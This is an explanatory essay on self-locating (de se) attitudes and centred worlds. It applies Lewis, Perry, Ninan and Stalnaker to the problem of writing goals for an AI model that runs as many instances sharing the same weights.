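# Specifying goals for AI systems that run as many copies: self-locating attitudes and de se content

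## One model, many instances, and three ways to write a goal

A self-locating attitude is a belief or desire about one's own place in the world, such as who one is, where one is, or what time it is now. Philosophers also call such attitudes *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". The standard example comes from John Perry, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with it. Perry follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, trying to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him about the mess, and eventually realises that he is that shopper. He had believed all along that somebody was making a mess, but until then he had not believed that he himself was making it.

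Desires can be self-locating too, and this matters for AI systems because a developer trains a model once and then runs it as many processes at the same time. Whoever writes a goal for the model writes it for all of those processes. If the goal contains "I" or "my", the word may refer to something different in each one.

### What the instances of a model share

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Training sets the weights. The operator then loads them onto graphics processors (GPUs), and every conversation uses the same weights.

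One copy of a model's weights can serve many conversations at once. As *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) explains, a server groups requests into a batch and advances the whole batch one step at a time. In each step, the GPU reads the weights from its memory once and uses them for every request in the batch. In online services, requests usually join and leave between steps, so the batch size keeps changing. A large service repeats this across many machines. *Vesta* (2026) describes a scheduler that sends each arriving request to one of a group of GPU servers, each with its own replica of the model.

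A store called the key-value cache keeps the conversations apart. For each token, the model computes pairs of vectors at every layer, a key that works like an index entry and a value that holds the information, and it looks these up when it predicts later tokens. Every active request has its own cache, according to *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026), and the cache grows with each token, so a busy server can run out of memory and have to evict requests. On one model that *Vesta* covers, a single request of 64,000 tokens takes up 10 gigabytes. Servers reuse cached blocks when two requests begin with the same text, which avoids repeating the computation but doesn't let one conversation read another.

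Engineers often use the word "instance" for a machine. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish the *physical instance*, a piece of hardware running the model, from the *virtual instance*, the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. The two don't correspond one to one, because one GPU can process several conversations in parallel and one conversation can move between servers, with one pass in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California (an example they take from the philosopher David Chalmers). From here on, "instance" means a virtual instance, which is one running process of a model with its own context and inputs. Copies are instances that share weights.

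Copies always share the same weights. They also share a prompt if the operator puts the same standing instructions in front of every conversation. Each instance normally has its own context, meaning all the text it has received and produced so far. Whether copies share memory and tools depends on how the developer builds the system.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working search product that runs on Claude models. A lead agent plans the research, saves the plan to external memory because the system truncates contexts longer than 200,000 tokens, and starts three to five subagents in parallel. Each subagent has its own context window, prompt and tools. At the time, the subagents could not coordinate while they worked. In the version that Anthropic compared with a single agent, the lead ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on Claude Sonnet 4,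 so the subagents were copies of one another but not of the lead.

Identical copies are a stricter case because they share their weights, every input and their whole internal state. The same prompt is not enough to keep two copies identical. Anthropic found that its agents behaved differently from run to run even when the prompts matched. One reason is that a model usually draws its next token at random from the probabilities it has computed, so two identical instances diverge at the first token where the draws differ.

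### Worlds, properties and centres

Suppose two instances of one model, A and B, are running at the same time, and exactly one of them will get a credit, such as a budget for one more round of searches. In situation w1, A gets the credit. In situation w2, B gets it. The two situations don't differ in any other way that matters.

A *possible world* is a complete way for things to be. w1 is one and w2 is another.

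A *proposition*, in the sense David Lewis (1979) gives the word in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, is the set of possible worlds where it is true. The proposition that A gets the credit contains w1 but not w2. A proposition is true or false of a whole world, regardless of who considers it, so if A and B both believe that A gets the credit, either both are right or both are wrong.

A *property*, again in Lewis's sense, is the set of all possible individuals that have it. Getting the credit is a property that A has in w1 and B has in w2. Lewis also counts properties that a thing has through its relations to other things, and even the property of inhabiting a world where people some day live on five planets. Every proposition therefore has a corresponding property. For the proposition that A gets the credit, it is the property of inhabiting a world where A gets the credit, which everything in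 w1 has and nothing in w2 has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such properties "boring". The "interesting" ones, such as getting the credit, belong to some inhabitants of a world but not others, and no proposition corresponds to them.

A *centred world* is a possible world with one inhabitant marked as the centre, the one that counts as "I". For example, (w1, B) is the world where A gets the credit, with B marked. Lewis credits the idea to W. V. Quine, who gave the example of a cat that is being chased by a dog and wants to be on the roof. Some worlds contain a cat just like it on a roof and another just like it in a dog's jaws, and such a world would seem to be both what the cat wants and what it fears. Marking one cat solves this, because the cat wants the centred worlds whose marked cat is on the roof and fears those whose marked cat is in the dog's jaws. Quine marked a point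 in space and time. Lewis suggests marking the inhabitant directly, and the Encyclopedia adds a time, since "I have the credit now" can be true of an instance at one moment and false of it at the next. The example of A and B doesn't need times, so a pair of a world and an instance is enough.

Properties and sets of centred worlds carry the same information, and either can serve as the content of a desire about oneself. According to Turner's *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, a property depicts the world from the subject's viewpoint, whereas a proposition depicts it from no particular viewpoint.

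A *utility function* gives each possibility a number, higher for better. The function U(w) takes a world, as when U(w1) = 1 and U(w2) = 0. The function u(w, i) takes a centred world, and its value may depend on which instance i is at the centre, as when u(w1, A) = 1 and u(w1, B) = 0. Any U can be written as a u that ignores its second argument. A u can be written as a U only if u(w, i) = u(w, j) for every world w and every two instances i and j in it. A goal is *uncentred* if it meets this condition and *centred* otherwise.

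The rest of decision theory hardly changes. As Lewis observes, an agent still has probabilities and utilities over a space of points and still weights the utilities by the probabilities. The points are now places within worlds rather than whole worlds.

### One credit, three goals

A designer could give A and B any of these goals about the credit:

- "that A gets it" (a *named* goal: an uncentred goal that picks out an instance by a name, serial number or description);
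- "that I get it" (a centred goal, where "I" means the instance that has the goal, though what the word picks out in an AI system is open to dispute);
- "that some instance gets it" (an uncentred goal, impartial between the two).

Let a goal have the value 1 where it is satisfied and 0 where it isn't.

| Goal | (w1, A) | (w1, B) | (w2, A) | (w2, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| that A gets it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
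| that I get it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| that some instance gets it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We can see what a goal means for an instance by keeping the instance fixed and comparing the worlds. With "that A gets it", both A and B have 1 in w1 and 0 in w2, so both rank w1 above w2. B's aim is then for A to get the credit, which may look odd but is what the sentence specifies. With "that I get it", A still ranks w1 above w2, but B ranks w2 above w1, so the designer has given the two instances opposite preferences by installing the same sentence in both.

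The centred goal puts A and B in complete opposition, because their values add up to 1 in each of the two worlds. Suppose that each instance knows which one it is, and that both think w1 has probability *p*. The centred goal then has an expected value of *p* for A and 1 − *p* for B, so an action that raises *p* is exactly as good by A's goal as it is bad by B's. The named goal has an expected value of *p* for both, so they have no conflict.

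The bottom row is all ones, so the impartial goal gives neither instance a reason to prefer w1 to w2. Now add a world w0 in which the credit expires unused. The impartial goal has the value 0 there at both instances, so both will work to avoid it. The centred goal also has the value 0 at both instances in w0, but under it A is indifferent between w0 and w2, since A goes without the credit either way, and B is likewise indifferent between w0 and w1. If B controls the switch and has to choose between handing the credit to A and letting it expire, the centred goal gives B no reason to hand it over. Both instances would still rather toss a fair coin for the credit (expected value one half) than let it expire, so they have some room to bargain even though their goals are opposed.

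Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, makes the same point about wording with two nationalists. Both believe "my country right or wrong", but if they live in different countries, they have different preferences. If each replaces "my" with the name of his country, they no longer hold the same view. Armstrong applies this to Sleeping Beauty, a thought experiment about a woman who may wake twice with no memory of the first waking, so that the two wakings are in effect two copies of her. If she is selfish, both copies have the identically worded preference "everything to me!", but they disagree about which outcome is better because each wants the gain for herself. If she is devoted to some cause, or cares equally about everyone's wellbeing, her copies agree whether the preference is written with a pronoun or a name.

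Different sentences can also express a preference for the same worlds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person wants to lead and another wants to follow. They would word their desires differently, and they behave differently, but both favour the worlds where the first leads and the second follows. Matching sentences are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement about how the world should go. To know whether two instances will work toward the same outcome, one has to evaluate the goal at each of them.

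In w1 the named and impartial goals are both satisfied, but whether the centred goal, "that I get it", is satisfied depends on the instance. Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, draws a similar distinction for beliefs. Two people can share a belief *type*, such as the belief each would express with "I am being chased by a bear", when only one of them is being chased. The type is therefore neither true nor false on its own. Truth belongs to the belief *token*, which can be thought of as the type paired with a particular believer. Goals can be treated the same way. A and B share one goal type, but in w1 A's token is satisfied and B's is not. A designer who wants a single score for the whole system would therefore have to add a rule for combining the instances' values, such as a sum or an average. With this goal the sum is 1 in both w1 and w2, so a designer who used the sum would be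 indifferent between two outcomes that the instances themselves would contest.

This matters mainly because designers don't always write to instances one at a time. Prompts can differ between instances. For example, Anthropic's lead agent writes a separate task for each subagent. But every conversation usually gets the same standing instructions, and training changes the weights, which all copies share. Whatever goal ends up in the weights is therefore present in every copy, including copies nobody had in mind during training.

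A designer in that position has to decide whether the goal should take one value per world, the same for every copy, or a value that depends on which copy has the goal. Some requests to AI systems sound like the first kind ("see that the customer gets the refund"), and others sound like the second ("finish your task", "stay within your budget"). If the designer wants the second kind, can a single text express it without the word "I", using a name or description that works in every copy?

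## Why some goals are properties and not propositions

A designer who wants every copy to look after its own share might try replacing the word "I" in the goal with a name or a description. Philosophers found a problem with this substitution in the case of beliefs, when they asked what someone learns on finding out "that's me". Their examples suggest that no name or description can replace "I" in such beliefs, and the argument also applies to desires and then to utility functions.

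### What the shopper found out

When Perry realises that he is the shopper with the torn sack, he stops following the trail and rearranges the sack in his own cart. His behaviour changes because his beliefs change, so we ought to be able to say which belief he gains. He comes to believe that a certain person is making a mess, and the difficulty is how to pick that person out.

Perry would express the belief that led him to rearrange his cart with "I", and neither a description nor his name can replace that word. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Perry could have believed that "the only bearded man in a blue shirt in the shop" was making the mess and gone on chasing him, not realising that he fitted the description himself. His name fails in the same way. If Perry had forgotten that he was John Perry, he could have believed that John Perry was making a mess and searched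 the aisles for him. Everyone else in the supermarket could believe it too, and none of them would rearrange their carts.

Time raises the same problem. In another of Perry's examples, a professor wants to be punctual for a department meeting and correctly believes that it begins at noon. At noon he is still sitting in his office, and he gets up only when he comes to believe that it begins *now*.

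Sceptics about the de se reply that the shopper's case is just the puzzle of knowing one thing under two names, like Superman and Clark Kent, and Ninan agrees about this case. He thinks a different case of Perry's shows a problem that only first-person attitudes have. Al and Betty are hiking, and a bear is chasing Al. Both know the bear is after Al and want it to leave, and neither is confused about who is who. Al believes something he would express as "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", and this belief and his desire for the bear to leave motivate him to roll up.

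Ninan observes that we normally predict what people will do from generalisations such as "anyone with this belief and this desire will, other things being equal, be inclined to roll up in a ball". Betty wants the bear to leave, as Al does, and if the content of Al's belief is a proposition, she can believe it too. The generalisation then predicts that Betty will roll up in a ball, although the bear isn't chasing her and she would do better to run for help. A designer relies on similar generalisations when she expects one installed goal to have the same sort of effect in every copy.

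### Lingens and the two gods

Rudolf Lingens, another of Perry's characters, has lost his memory and is wandering in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he still doesn't know who or where he is until he can say that this is aisle five, floor six, and that he is Lingens. In Lewis's terms, each book lets Lingens rule out some possible worlds, so he learns more about which world he lives in, but not where in that world he is. Lewis compares this kind of knowledge to a map with no dot for the map's own location, which can be entirely accurate and still not show a reader where he is.

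Lewis accepts that Lingens could work out where he is from a book stating that exactly one person in the world is having the perceptions he is having, and that this person is Lingens in aisle five. But Lewis points out that Lingens would also be relying on a belief he didn't get from any book, that he himself is having those perceptions. That belief already concerns his place in the world, since other people in the same world are having different ones. An instance of a model that can read a full log of its system is in a similar position. The log may record that the instance handling a request about flights to Lisbon got the credit, but an instance can use this only if it can tell whether it is the one handling that request.

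In Lewis's example, two gods inhabit the same world and know exactly which world it is, so they know every true proposition. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. (Lewis suggests that perhaps they see every part of their world equally well and so can't tell where they are looking from.) If the god on the tallest mountain found out that he lived there, he would learn something, but it couldn't be a proposition, because he already knew every true one.

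Haecceitists think that two worlds can differ only in which individual is which. They could say that the gods don't really know which world is theirs. On this view, there is a world V exactly like the gods' world W except that the gods have traded places, so a god who doesn't know which mountain he is on doesn't know whether he is in W or V. Lewis grants that there is such a world and supposes that the god on the tallest mountain knows he is in W. The god still doesn't know which of the two mountains in W he lives on. His sentence "I am on the tallest mountain" expresses a proposition that he knows to be true, but he doesn't know that his sentence expresses it.

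The Encyclopedia says that it is natural to worry about resting a theory on intuitions about cases as strange as that of the gods. Examples of not knowing which individual one is have to be strange because an ordinary person nearly always knows some description that fits only him. Identical copies of a model, however, share every input, so if two copies had a complete description of the system, neither could tell from its inputs which one it was.

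### Lewis's two theses and the test for a proposition

Lewis argues that a property can serve as the content of an attitude wherever a proposition can, and also in some cases where no proposition can. He does not object to people using the word "proposition" for something more like a sentence, which could contain an "I".

The claim that a property can always take the place of a proposition rests on mapping each proposition *p* to the property of inhabiting a world where *p* is true. In terms of centred worlds, this property is the set of all pairs (w, i) in which w belongs to *p*. Different propositions map to different properties. If *p* and *q* differ, some world belongs to only one of them, and anyone living in that world has only the corresponding property. We can therefore recover each proposition from its property.

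This argument requires the world in question to have an inhabitant. Lewis ensures this by counting each world as an inhabitant of itself. If we mark only instances as centres, we leave out the worlds where no instance runs. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects to Lewis that people have desires about worlds where they themselves don't exist.

Only some properties correspond to propositions, namely those that, in each world, either all the inhabitants have or none do. The map takes each proposition *p* to the property of inhabiting a world where *p* is true, which everyone has in worlds where *p* is true and no one has in the others. Conversely, if a property is had by all or none of the inhabitants of each world, let *p* be the set of worlds where they all have it. That property is then the property of inhabiting a world in *p*.

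The credit example has two worlds and four centred worlds. Propositions are sets of worlds and properties are sets of centred worlds, so there are four propositions and sixteen properties. Four of the properties correspond to propositions, and the other twelve divide the instances in at least one world. The goal "that I get it" is the set containing (w1, A) and (w2, B), which divides the instances in both worlds.

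### The same test for utilities

The same test, applied to numbers, determines whether a goal is uncentred. If a function u gives two instances in the same world different values, it can't be rewritten as a U, because U assigns only one number to each world.

We can apply this test to requests made to an AI system. Consider a world where instance A overspends and instance B doesn't. "Stay within your budget" has the value 0 at A and 1 at B, so it fails the test and is a centred goal. "See that every instance stays within its budget" has the value 0 at both, so it passes. Only the second goal gives B a reason to stop A from overspending.

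The result of the test also depends on which worlds we consider. Suppose we consider only worlds where the operator gives a credit to both instances or to neither. Then "that I get one" has the same value at A and at B, and we can't tell it apart from "that some instance gets one". To distinguish the two goals, we have to add a world where only one instance gets a credit.

A goal can fail the test without giving the instances anything to disagree about. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change which choices it favours. Suppose u(w, B) is ten more than u(w, A) in every world w. This function fails the test, but A and B rank all worlds and all gambles in the same order, so one U could guide them both. The extra ten means that it is better to be B, but this affects no decision if no choice can turn one instance into the other.

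Rescaling doesn't help with "that I get it", because A and B rank w1 and w2 in opposite orders. A single U would have to rank w1 above, below, or level with w2, and each ranking is wrong for at least one instance.

### From belief to desire

Many everyday desires are for properties that some people have and others lack. Lewis mentions wanting to be healthy and wanting to visit Swindon. These examples don't yet show that desires must have properties as their contents, because a desire for a property might always just be a desire for some proposition to be true.

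Lewis returns to the gods to rule this out. Suppose the two gods like their world so much that they want to live in that world and no other. They then want every proposition that is true there to be true, and every other proposition to be false. But neither much minds which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would gain a desire without wanting any further proposition to be true.

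In Nolan's example, two amnesiacs, D and E, wake up in hospital wards that look exactly the same. Each learns that he is one of the two, that E will probably recover smoothly, and that D faces hours of painful surgery. Each wants not to be D, but only E has what he wants.

It is hard to find a proposition that both patients could want to be true. The proposition that D is not D is false in every world, and the proposition that E is not D is true in every world, whatever anybody wants. But both patients can want to have the same property, that of being someone other than D. This desire corresponds to the set of pairs (w, i) in which i is not D. In the actual world, the pair with E at the centre belongs to this set and the pair with D at the centre doesn't, so the desire fails the test.

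Someone could still insist that D's desire is the impossible one, that D not be D, and that this description is misleading but not false. Nolan replies that first-person states differ psychologically from third-person ones, whatever we call their contents. Believing "I am going to have painful surgery" motivates a patient differently from believing that D is going to have it, even though he will quickly move from one belief to the other if he learns that he is D.

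No action could make D someone else, so a desire of this kind leads to hope or dread more than to plans. A closely related desire can guide action. Suppose each patient wants to avoid the operation, and swapping their charts would send the surgeon to E's ward instead of D's. D then has a reason to swap the charts and E has a reason to leave them alone, but neither can tell which reason is his until he learns whether he is D or E.

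### A goal for one instance and a goal for all of them

Once an instance knows which one it is, it can plan with an ordinary utility function over worlds and no longer needs centred worlds. If A knows that it is A, it can fix i = A in u(w, i). This gives u(·, A), which is also the utility function for the named goal "that A gets it". B can likewise use u(·, B), the utility function for "that B gets it".

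No proposition captures the goal that A and B share. We can describe this goal as a set of centred worlds, as Lewis would, or as a rule that takes an instance and returns a proposition, so that A yields "that A gets it" and B yields "that B gets it". The rule is close to Perry's account. According to the Encyclopedia, Perry keeps propositions as the things people believe and adds the *state* by which they believe them. Two people who would each say "my pants are on fire" believe different propositions, one about each of them, but they are in the same state, which explains why they behave alike. Lewis thinks this account works as well as his own but is needlessly complicated. The difference doesn't matter for the designer's purposes, because on both accounts what all the copies share is not a proposition.

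Lewis uses another of Perry's examples to argue against saying that A and B have different goals instead of a shared one. A madman called Heimson believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Hume believed the same of himself, and Heimson's head may match Hume's in every respect that bears on what he believes, yet Hume was right and Heimson is wrong. Lewis says that both men ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, which only Hume has. He rejects the alternative, that the two men believe different things. He argues that we assign contents to beliefs and desires mainly to describe what is going on in the head and how it leads to action, and that contents that differ when the heads match are no use for this.

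This argument is stronger for identical copies than for Heimson, because the copies' internal states match by definition. If we say two such copies have different goals, we can still score each correctly, but we lose the simplest explanation of why they behave alike.

Propositions describe agreement better than properties do. Al and Betty agree that the bear is chasing Al because they believe the same proposition, but Betty does not ascribe to herself the property that Al ascribes to himself. Ninan's *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?* takes the lesson of the de se to be that no single kind of content can both explain action and account for agreement. Caie and Ninan's *First-Person Propositions* (2025) favors propositions because of agreement and communication, though it keeps self-ascribed properties as something that follows from what a person believes.

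So far we have assumed that the instance knows which copy it is. Suppose instead that it gives probability *q* to being A and, independently, probability *p* to w1. The expected value of "that I get it" is then *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), so raising *p* by a small amount changes the value by 2*q* − 1 times that amount. With *q* = 1, the instance has as much reason to bring about w1 as it would if it knew it was A. With *q* = 0.9 it has 80% as much reason, and with *q* = 0.5 it has none, because the possible gain as A is cancelled by an equally likely loss as B.

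Lewis works through a choice of this sort using Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Suppose Lingens has learned from the books that one amnesiac is lost on the sixth floor of the Stanford library, where the way out is down, and another is lost on one of the lower floors of the stacks in Widener Library, where the way out is up. He has worked out that he is one of the two, but not which.

| What the two amnesiacs do | If he is the one at Stanford | If he is the one in Widener |
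|---|---|---|
| Both go down | gets out | stays lost |
| Stanford down, Widener up | gets out | gets out |
| Stanford up, Widener down | stays lost | stays lost |
| Both go up | stays lost | gets out |

Each of the four rows is a kind of world. Which amnesiac Lingens is affects the value of his goal only in the top and bottom rows. The two cells in the top row represent positions in the same world, which Lewis notes are about 3,000 miles apart, and Lingens can't deliberate sensibly unless he can value them differently.

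### What it takes for a property to be one's own goal

The property of getting the credit is a set of possible individuals and doesn't concern anyone in particular, so A's relation to the property has to make it A's goal that *A* should have it. For belief, Lewis calls this relation *self-ascription*, so to believe "I am standing" is to self-ascribe the property of standing. For desire, the relation is wanting to have the property.

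Self-ascribing a property takes more than ascribing it to the person one happens to be. The Encyclopedia describes a man who looks into a mirror, takes it for a window, and sees flames creeping up somebody's trouser leg. He believes that the man he sees has burning trousers. He is that man, but he doesn't self-ascribe having burning trousers, or do anything about them, until he realises he is looking at himself. In *De Se Beliefs, Self-Ascription, and Primitiveness*, Wüstholz (2017) describes the difference as structural. Ordinary ascription relates a thinker, an individual and a property, whereas self-ascription relates only a thinker and a property.

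In lecture notes, Holton (2005) remarked that Lewis makes two separate moves. He changes the contents from propositions to properties, and he makes self-ascription the basic relation, so the first-person element doesn't have to be part of the content. In *Primitive Self-Ascription*, Holton (2015) argued that readers had overlooked the second move, especially those who know the theory in terms of centred worlds. This move requires Lewis to treat self-ascription as fundamental and impossible to analyse. According to Holton, this commits him to an almost Cartesian starting point, and beliefs expressed with "we", or with a first-person pronoun that isn't the subject of the sentence, become unmanageably complex. The difficulty with "we" could matter in a system of many copies, because a designer may well want to use "we" in the instructions to a team.

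Wüstholz argues that replacing propositions with properties as contents doesn't achieve much without self-ascription. Lewis gives the beliefs "Beta is happy" and "I am such that Beta is happy" the same content, the property of inhabiting a world where Beta is happy, but Wüstholz thinks that only the second is really de se. He finds the usual explanations of self-ascription circular, question-begging or epistemically problematic, and concludes that it has to be primitive. Lewis would not accept the example, since on his view all belief is self-ascription and the two sentences express one belief. The argument's weight therefore depends on whether one hears a difference between them.

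Lewis's defenders reply that he owes no more of an explanation than his rivals do. The standard possible-worlds theory describes a person's beliefs by the set of worlds compatible with them, and it doesn't explain "compatible" in simpler terms. Lewis only replaces the worlds with centred worlds. A property is true or false only of an individual, just as "it is raining" is true or false only at a place and time, and Lewis stipulates that the relevant individual is the believer. "Self-ascription" is then a name for this stipulation, and the believer needs no further mental act. This seems a fair answer to the charge that Lewis introduces a special mystery. But his defenders also concede Holton's main point, because they leave the notion of a first-person belief unexplained.

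For goals, the stipulation corresponds to a part of the specification that is easy to leave out. The function u(w, i) gives a value for every instance, but it does not specify that B should use the values in its own column. If a fault made B's planner look up u(·, A) instead, B would work to get A the credit, even though the utility function was unchanged. A complete specification therefore needs both the function and a rule that each instance substitutes itself for i.

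## Attempts to state these goals as propositions

The simplest way to avoid the word "I" is to number the instances and use the numbers in their goals. "That I get the credit" becomes "that instance 7 gets the credit", which is an ordinary proposition. This works well for an outside operator, who can read that instance 7 is short of credit, look up the process and help it. It works less well when instance 7 itself has to act on the sentence.

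### Serial numbers and descriptions

Suppose that instances 7 and 8 are running and that one of them has a button. If it presses the button, it gets the credit, and if it doesn't, the other instance does. The instance with the button has the goal "that instance 7 gets the credit" and gives probability *q* to being instance 7. Pressing then achieves its goal with probability *q*, and not pressing achieves it with probability 1 − *q*. If the instance has no idea which number it is (*q* = 0.5), it has no reason to prefer either option. If its goal is instead "that I get the credit", pressing is certain to achieve it whatever *q* is, so the instance doesn't need to know its number.

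The operator could supply this information by starting each instance with a line such as "You are instance 7". But the instance has to take "you" as referring to itself and conclude "I am instance 7". If "I" were just another name for instance 7, the conclusion would be that instance 7 is instance 7, which every instance already knows. The instance instead learns something that is true of instance 7 and false of instance 8 in the same world, so it fails the constancy test for a proposition. The serial number removes the self-locating element from the goal, but the instance needs a self-locating belief to use the goal.

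That belief can also become false without any change in the instance's memory. Suppose the operator forks instance 7, copying it in the middle of its work. Both processes now remember being instance 7, and both have the goal that instance 7 gets the credit. If "instance 7" still refers only to the original, the new process will work for the original while believing it is working for itself. If the name refers to both, the goal no longer specifies which one should get the credit. The operator can register the new process as instance 8, but the number in its memory is still 7. Unix systems deal with a similar problem by returning zero to the new process and the new process's number to the old one, so that the same program can continue differently in each. This helps only because each process treats the value it receives as information about itself.

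A designer could try a description in place of a number, such as "the instance handling the request about Lisbon". Ninan argues against all such replacements, using a universe in which two separate regions are exactly alike. If Perry, the shopper with the torn sack, thinks he might live in such a universe, he doesn't believe of any qualitative description that it fits exactly one person. He therefore doesn't believe, of any such description, that the one person who fits it is making a mess, but he can still believe that he himself is making one.

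Two identical copies that know they are a pair are also in this position, without any strange cosmology, because they share every input. A description that fits only one of them, such as "the process on the machine nearest the door", is no use to either, since neither can tell whether it is the one described. A copy could instead use "the process that is producing this very word", which fits only one process, but "this" then plays the role that "I" did before.

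### One rule, many propositions

Perhaps the mistake was to look for one proposition. In his work on indexicals, which are words like "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on the context, the philosopher David Kaplan distinguished the *character* of an expression from its *content*. Millikan, in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, explains character as a function from the context of a word to what the word refers to there. For "I", that is whoever produces the word. The content of a sentence is the proposition we get by applying its character in a context. "I get the credit" has the same character everywhere, but when instance 7 produces it, its content is that instance 7 gets the credit, and when instance 8 produces it, its content is that instance 8 does.

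Kaplan held that we sort psychological states by character when we explain and predict what people do, which is a reason to identify the goal with the character rather than the content. We can also test a particular system by copying the whole state of instance 7 into a new instance, 9. Instance 9 will try to get instance 7 the credit if the state contained the proposition, and will try to get the credit itself if the state contained the rule. Watching instance 7 before the copy might not have told us which it had, because it would have done the same things either way.

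A centred goal in a model's weights has to be a rule, since training could hardly have put in a separate proposition for each future instance. A context or a shared memory can contain either a rule or a proposition about a particular instance. If instance 7 saves the note "I still need the credit" and instance 8 loads it as its own, instance 8 will take the note to be about itself. If the note is instead "instance 7 still needs the credit", instance 8 will try to get instance 7 the credit. A developer who lets instances continue each other's work should decide which of these results she wants.

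The rule by itself is neither satisfied nor unsatisfied, so we still need the content to judge whether the goal has been met. Perry's theory, described in the previous section, uses both, a first-person state to explain action and a proposition to explain agreement. Ninan finds a weakness in the second part. Suppose neither of us knows that I am called DN. I believe that I am in danger and that DN is not, while you believe that DN is in danger and that I am not. On Perry's account, we both believe the proposition that this one man is in danger, so we count as agreeing, even though we would start to argue as soon as we talked.

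Something similar could happen with instances. Instance 7, which doesn't know its number, reports that it has run out of credit and that instance 7 hasn't. A monitor, which hasn't matched the report to a number, believes that the process sending it has plenty of credit and that instance 7 has run out. Since the sender is instance 7, both believe the proposition that this process has run out. An engineer who compared only the propositions would conclude that they agreed and miss their dispute about which process to top up.

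### Keeping propositions as the contents of attitudes

Ninan shows that anyone who takes the contents of attitudes to be propositions must reject one of two assumptions. The first is that Betty can believe what Al believes when he thinks "I am being chased by a bear". The second is that anyone who believes it believes that he or she is being chased. Suppose both assumptions hold, and a bear is chasing Al but not Betty. If Betty believes what Al believes, she is wrong and he is right. The same content is then true for Al and false for Betty, but a proposition cannot be true for one person and false for another.

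Lewis accepts this result and says that the content is a property. Gottlob Frege denied that Betty could believe what Al believes, because he thought each person is presented to himself in a way he is presented to nobody else. Such private contents wouldn't help a designer, who couldn't write one down for all the copies or even grasp it herself. The remaining option is that Betty can believe the same proposition as Al without believing that she herself is being chased. Most recent attempts to save propositions are versions of this option.

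Robert Stalnaker has developed the best-known version. According to *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models*, he uses centred worlds to describe the believer's state but keeps ordinary propositions as the contents of belief. A model links each subject in each world to the centred worlds compatible with what that subject believes there. Lewis could accept this, but Stalnaker adds the constraint that no two of these centred worlds have the same world and different centres. Anyone who doesn't know who he is therefore doesn't know which world he is in, and Lewis's two gods are impossible.

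Suppose that Lingens, the amnesiac in the library, is hungry. For all he knows, he is Perry in another world, where Perry is hungry and Lingens has just eaten. "I am hungry" is true of the centre in both possibilities, so he knows that he is hungry, but he doesn't know that Lingens is hungry, because that is false in the second possibility.

Stalnaker's constraint lets us turn a centred goal into an uncentred one. For each world x that an instance considers possible, there is exactly one individual f(x) that it might be in x, so we can define U(x) = u(x, f(x)), an ordinary utility function over worlds. If an instance doesn't know whether it is A or B, or which of them gets the credit, Lewis would describe its situation with two worlds and four centred worlds. Stalnaker needs four worlds, because w1 and w2 must each be split into one where the instance is A and one where it is B. "That I get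 it" is then a proposition that is true in two of the four.

This conversion has two limits. First, if A and B are identical copies in matching surroundings, the two versions of w1 differ only in which individual is which. The method then requires the haecceitist's view that worlds can differ in that way alone, and Lewis thought his argument from the gods worked even if that view is true. Second, each instance has its own function f, so the conversion must be done separately for each. It yields one proposition for A and another for B, but none that a designer could install in both.

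It is also hard to report what the subjects of these models know. Lingens doesn't know that Lingens has eaten, because he hasn't. But for all he knows, he is Perry, and Lingens is somebody else who has eaten and knows it. So he doesn't know that Lingens lacks this knowledge. Similarly, if instance 7 lost track of its number, it could answer "What don't you know?" but not "What doesn't instance 7 know?" *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* proves that such failures of self-knowledge disappear in a language whose only term for a person is "I". But this "I" may express a way of thinking about oneself that nobody else can share.

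### Propositionalism and proprietism

Caie and Ninan call the view that we believe and know propositions *propositionalism*, and Lewis's view that we believe and know properties *proprietism*. Their main argument against proprietism is that it has no good account of agreement. Self-ascribing the same property isn't enough for two people to agree. If it were, Hume and the madman Heimson would agree when each believed that he was Hume. It also isn't enough for two people's beliefs to have the same truth value in every world. Heimson and a man called Marcus might each believe that he is Hume. Neither could have been Hume, so their beliefs are false in every world, yet they disagree about who Hume is.

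Caie and Ninan then prove that, given some assumptions about what agreement requires, any proprietist account of agreement faces a problem. In one example, Lingens knows who he is but not whether he is talking to Lauben or to Harold, and the other man believes that he himself is tired. To agree with Lauben, Lingens would have to self-ascribe a property that he has in exactly the worlds where Lauben is tired, and to agree with Harold, one that he has in exactly the worlds where Harold is tired. No property meets both conditions, so there is no property that Lingens knows he could self-ascribe to agree with the man he is talking to. But people seem able to communicate in such situations, and so do instances that receive a message without knowing which other instance sent it.

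The proof assumes that two beliefs agree only if they have the same truth value in every possible world. A proprietist could say that they only need to match in the worlds Lingens considers possible. Lingens could then agree with the speaker by self-ascribing the property of talking to someone who is tired. Propositionalists have a simpler account, on which Lingens agrees by believing the same proposition as the speaker. But their advantage in this example is smaller than it looks, because Lingens can't tell Lauben from Harold and so doesn't know which proposition "I am tired" expresses.

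Caie and Ninan accept that the propositions a person believes don't fully determine what he self-ascribes. They use an example from Stalnaker in which Albert is in the kitchen, Boris is in the basement, and both know exactly who is where. The two men believe the same propositions about their locations, but only Albert believes that he himself is in the kitchen. Caie and Ninan offer two accounts of what else self-ascription depends on.

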